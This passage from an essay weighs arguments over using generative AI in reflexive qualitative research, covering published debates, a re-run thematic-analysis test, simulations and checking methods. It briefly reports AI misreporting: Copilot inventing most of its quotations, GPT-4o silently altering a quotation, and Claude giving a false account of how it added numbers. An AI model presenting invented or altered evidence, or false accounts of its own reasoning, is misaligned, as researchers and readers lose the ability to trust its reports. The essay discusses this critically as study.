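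The signatories could reply that researchers won't really do this. Researchers may accept plausible suggestions too easily, or notice less because they saw the model's reading first. Both worries seem like reasonable common sense to me, but they concern how researchers behave, and they would apply just as well to a model that understood everything.

Reflexive researchers would also still have most of their objections even if a model understood everything in the interviews. Pi and colleagues point out that a language model has no reliable social identity and can't examine its own position as a person can.

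Several replies to the letter accept much of what it says about the models but reject its conclusion. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the concerns about meaning-making, bias and environmental harm, but doesn't think they justify refusing every use. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, warn that a complete refusal would cut qualitative research off from developments elsewhere.

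De Paoli goes further and asks whether a system's analysis can come "close enough" to a human analyst's. He follows Alan Turing, who replaced the question of whether machines think with a test of what they can do. This is a sensible question about the product, but it won't persuade anyone who values the analysis partly for what the researcher goes through in making it, and who doesn't expect even two human analysts to produce similar analyses.

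### A failed test and a second attempt

The two sides have also argued over an experiment. In 2024, Jowsey and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot for a thematic analysis of each of five published sets of interviews. De Paoli re-examined one set, which Dunn and colleagues had collected from 12 parents and 21 practitioners for a study of parenting and mental health. For that set, Copilot had found eight themes, all about parents, and had invented most of its quotations.

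De Paoli blamed the design of the test. The researchers had put all the interviews into one prompt, asked for every step of the analysis at once, and hardly revised the prompt when the results were poor. He gave GPT-4o the same material in smaller portions and one step at a time. It produced 273 labelled quotations, from parents and practitioners alike, and he checked 21 of them against the transcripts:

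| Quotations | Dunn and colleagues | Copilot, one prompt | GPT-4o, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 57 | 0 | 17 |
| Altered or shortened | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Invented | 0 | 7 | 0 |

De Paoli counts all 21 as present in the data, which is slightly generous. One practitioner said that there was never any childcare "or school holidays or whatever", broke off, and started again with "we need to be able to provide". GPT-4o left out the words in between and gave the quotation as "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide", without marking the omission. This is still far better than inventing quotations, and it shows that the first test revealed little about what such models could do.

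The themes are less impressive. They include "Building Support Systems" and "Navigating Parenting Challenges", which are topics that someone could have listed before reading the interviews. The model also filed "Barriers to Effective Parenting" under two different themes. De Paoli therefore answers the charge that a model can't report what is in the interviews, but not the charge that it can't produce a theme of Braun and Clarke's kind. (GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do better at both.)

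His success also partly supports Nguyen and Welch's complaint about prompts. Dunn and colleagues had already analysed the same interviews by hand, so he could see that his procedure worked better. A researcher with new interviews has no such analysis, so she can't tell a good prompt from a bad one unless she analyses some of the interviews herself.

### Measuring meaning and interpreting it

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) sets aside whether language models understand language and proposes that they work with human experts to produce thick descriptions, accounts of what things mean to people, on a large scale. Kommers and colleagues start from the premise that large institutions can act only on what they can record, and mostly record numbers. Gross domestic product includes the purchase of a house but not what it means to choose a home. An anthropologist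 could describe this for one family, but no government could employ enough anthropologists to do so for everyone.

Kommers and colleagues' most concrete suggestion is rather thinner. A model would write a new coding scheme for each situation and then apply it. In a study of distress on social media, for example, the scheme might describe how enraged people use punctuation and score each post from 0 to 3. Professional coders would label some of the same posts as a check. But the institution would then be working with a number again, which is odd given the paper's title, *Meaning Is Not A Metric*. Someone could still look up the description behind a score, but working at scale is meant to make that rarely necessary. Kommers and colleagues also worry that, if their idea worked, a state could interpret everyone's posts to look for disloyal thoughts.

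In *Interpretivism and AI*, Carrie Friese (2026) objects when researchers equate measuring meaning with interpreting it. (She is not the Friese who replied to the open letter.) She discusses grounded theory, a method in which researchers code material line by line and build a theory from it. Its founders, Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss, came to disagree about coding. Glaser thought it uncovered existing social processes, while Strauss saw it as a way of interpreting what people do. The sociologist Laura Nelson, who developed a computational version, writes that the method can "measure meaning". Friese learned grounded theory from a student of Strauss and doesn't recognise it in that description.

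Friese accepts counting and once used it to choose which of many academic texts to read closely. But she complains that people who look for general patterns by measurement call their work interpretive because "positivist" has become an insult. She has a related concern about ATLAS.ti, a widely used coding program that now uses AI to suggest codes. According to her teacher, its developers consulted Strauss, and Friese asks whose version of grounded theory the suggestions follow. A researcher who accepts them adopts that version, probably without knowing whose it is.

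Friese was writing in a debate that the journal *Sociologica* published in August 2026. Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) see an opportunity for interpretive research in their contribution to the same debate, *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*. Older computer simulations treated people as if they followed a few simple rules, so their builders could ignore meaning. When a language model plays the simulated people, they can argue about a rule or reinterpret it. Builders then have to deal with meaning, even if no one has persuaded them that it matters.

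But as with Smallville, it is hard to know which assumptions went into such a simulation. The model's training text also includes social science, so a simulated town that confirms a famous finding may only be reproducing it from that text. The model has also picked up stereotypes from its training text. When Törnberg and Uitermark asked ChatGPT to draw an anthropologist and a physicist, it first produced an anthropologist in the style of Indiana Jones, with a fedora and a skull. It also made the anthropologist a woman, the physicist a man, and both of them white.

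Törnberg and Uitermark therefore recommend using the simulations as "tools for thinking", which raise questions, not as "tools for knowing", which answer them. Pardo-Guerra (2026), in *Machine Demons*, similarly doubts that machine learning will make a predictive science of society possible. Others think the discussion of method misses the point. Marres (2026), in *Social Physics, or the Interpretative Turn*, reports the view of Nick Gane and Roger Burrows that universities adopt AI mainly to save money, and that in some respects researchers don't get to choose, because AI is already part of the search engines and databases they rely on.

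### Reasons that don't depend on understanding

A researcher who publishes a reading has to be able to defend it, and a language model can't do this for her. Pi and colleagues warn that models can invent rationales that sound like theory but have little support in the material. A model's explanation of its own reading may also be false, as when Claude described adding two numbers by a method it hadn't used. This is a good reason not to list a model as an analyst, but a researcher can still use one if she can defend the reading from the interviews themselves.

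The loss of familiarity with the material is a more serious problem. Glessmer, following Nguyen-Trung and Friese, notes that researchers who skip the coding may not know their interviews well enough to tell whether the interviews support a conclusion or whether the research question is the right one. *Engaged and Responsible Scholarship* (2025) argues more broadly that placing a model between researchers and the people they study distorts the conditions for sound knowledge.

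Nguyen-Trung and Friese reply that people code because they can't keep a hundred interviews in mind at once. A model doesn't have this limitation, they argue, so researchers can get to know the interviews by questioning it about them. Whether this works depends on whether coding is only an aid to memory. Carrie Friese's account of her teacher, Adele Clarke, suggests that it isn't. While her students coded line by line, Clarke found herself listing on a large sheet of paper everything in the situation that the codes left out, and she developed this into a new method. A researcher who questions a model about her interviews learns mostly about things she has already thought to ask.

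Consent is a separate issue. A woman who tells an interviewer about her divorce has agreed to let the interviewer read the transcript, but not necessarily to let a company store it. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research*, a 2026 research note in *Qualitative Inquiry* that answers the calls for exclusion, points out that many models are open and run on a researcher's own computer. That largely solves the storage problem. But she may still mind a machine analysing what she said, and researchers can find that out only by asking her. They may no longer be able to ask the people in old recordings, such as the 1981 interview that Möbus used.

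Nguyen and Welch also object that nobody can fully explain how a model arrives at its output. De Paoli answers that people board aeroplanes without knowing how they work. But passengers trust aeroplanes because anyone can see that nearly all flights land safely. A bad interpretation is harder to detect, because it can still be published and convince readers.

Another difficulty is that companies replace their commercial models. *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted* (2025) concludes that this makes an analysis almost impossible to reproduce. Reproducibility seems the wrong test for reflexive research, because nobody expects a second researcher to get the same themes. Readers do need to trace each claim to the passages that support it, which requires the transcripts more than the model.

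The harm to workers and the environment counts against AI in every field, but the signatories connect it to interpretation by arguing that if a model can't do the work, there is no benefit to set against the harm. *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research* also mentions doubts about whether the promised efficiency gains are real or relevant in reflexive research. If a model did help, a researcher would have to weigh the benefit against the harm from her particular use, which is presumably smaller for a small model on a laptop than for a large commercial one.

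### The model proposes and the researcher decides

Most defenders of the models want something like the arrangement Floridi and colleagues recommend for hypotheses, in which people test the model's suggestions. In Nguyen-Trung and Friese's version, the model finds passages, summarises them and points out contrasts. The researcher decides what the passages mean and why they matter, and a suggestion becomes a theme only if she judges it meaningful. Nguyen-Trung and Friese agree with the critics that a prompt such as "familiarise yourself with the data" makes little sense, because the model has no self with a background to bring to the interviews. They also think it is incoherent to defend an interpretive use of AI by measuring its agreement with human coders.

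The researcher then has to check whether the interviews support each suggestion and whether the model missed anything that contradicts it. She can look up a quotation in a minute, but she can confirm a claim that nobody disagreed only by reading every interview.

The note in *Qualitative Inquiry* recommends holding out some of the material, which means that the researcher analyses part of it herself and compares the results. Suppose that she has 40 interviews, that four of them contradict a theme, and that the model has missed all four. If she reads ten interviews chosen at random, the chance that she finds at least one of the four is

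$$1-\binom{36}{10}\Big/\binom{40}{10}\approx 0.70$$

If only one interview contradicts the theme, the chance falls to 25%. One exception in 40 might not matter in a survey, but in interpretive research it may be the most interesting interview. Holding out material is therefore a reasonable way to check whether a model makes frequent errors, but it will often miss rare exceptions.

If a researcher writes down her own reading before she sees the model's, she can tell later what the model added. She should report which model she used, what she asked it, which interviews she read in full and how she checked the rest. Greenhalgh distinguishes analysis that AI leads from analysis that people lead. Readers can't easily tell which kind a study used from a statement that "the researcher made all final decisions", because a researcher who accepted every suggestion could say the same. It would help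 to report how many of the model's suggestions the researcher rejected, and why.

*No life, no understanding* (2026) describes a more modest approach, in which people did all the interpreting and AI agents were useful for the work around it, such as keeping a record of how the analysis developed.

### A model that argues back

Ahluwalia, Wilde and colleagues (2026), in *From bullshit to friction*, agree with Jowsey and colleagues that language models can't do reflexive analysis. But they think researchers can use a model as a devil's advocate, because its objections may help researchers notice their own assumptions. They use "bullshit" in a philosophical sense, for text produced without regard for whether it is true.

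This requires little of the model, because an objection can be useful even if whatever produced it understands nothing. Suppose a researcher is sure Anna was signalling, and a model objects that she may have been teasing another player. The researcher checks her notes and finds that she never recorded where Anna was looking. Even if the objection is wrong, it has led her to a gap in her evidence. If it had been silly, she would have lost only a few minutes.

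However, a model that has learned from what people usually write will tend to raise the usual objections, much as the simulated interviewees in Kapania and colleagues' study told conventional stories. Such an objection could lead the researcher away from an unusual but correct reading and back to the familiar one. She should check the model's alternative against the material as strictly as her own reading, and shouldn't treat disagreement as evidence that she is wrong. She should report the objections that changed her analysis and explain why she rejected any other serious ones. To find out whether the model is worth using, she could compare its objections with those of a colleague who has read the same notes.

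### People at both ends

Neumann and Dirksen (2025), in *Symbol grounding for generative AI*, describe a method in which people interpret both the input and the output of a simulation. The simulation follows explicit rules and is not a language model. The method began when police brought researchers the puzzle of why a group of drug dealers had started killing each other instead of making money together.

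The researchers first interpreted police interrogations that described many acts of aggression, from bringing a blackmailed man's children home from kindergarten to pointing machine guns at people. One victim said "I paid but I'm alive", while others tried to kill the offender. The researchers concluded that the reaction depended on whether the victim took the aggression as a demand for trust or as a breach of it. They turned these interpretations into rules of the form "if this happens, the person does that", and linked each rule to the passages it was based on.

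The simulation then applied the rules in new combinations and assembled the linked passages into stories. In one story, Toby comes to mistrust Achim, who has embezzled his money. They meet at their lawyer's office to work out the sum, and Achim does as Toby asks. In the real case, three men with machine guns were waiting for Achim at the office and forced him to his knees. The researchers interpreted the story step by step using objective hermeneutics, the method Dörpinghaus and Tiemann applied to a greeting. They judged it a plausible account of what could have happened, which let them ask what difference the guns had made.

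Neumann and Dirksen present this as a lesson for AI about the symbol grounding problem. It shows how a machine-assembled text can remain connected to particular events. But people make that connection when they write the rules and read the stories, so the simulation is no better grounded than before. This is close to what Floridi and colleagues say about borrowed meaning, except that here one can look up what the machine borrowed and from whom.

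The researchers have to check that each rule is a fair reading of its passages, and that the finished story makes sense as a sequence of human actions. They should report the rules, the links and the disagreements among the interpreters. Even then, they can only show that the story is plausible, because the meeting it describes never took place. They also have to say where the material came from. The police collected it for criminal investigations, and the people in the interrogations were talking to the police. Neumann and Dirksen mention that the researchers received only anonymous data and had ethical clearance, and that the request came from an internal analysis unit, not from prosecutors.

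A language model could write a much livelier story about Toby and Achim from the same interrogations. But any detail might come from the interrogations or from a crime novel in the model's training text. Even if the researchers asked the model to cite a source for every sentence, they would have to check each one, because the model would have generated the citations in the same way as the story.
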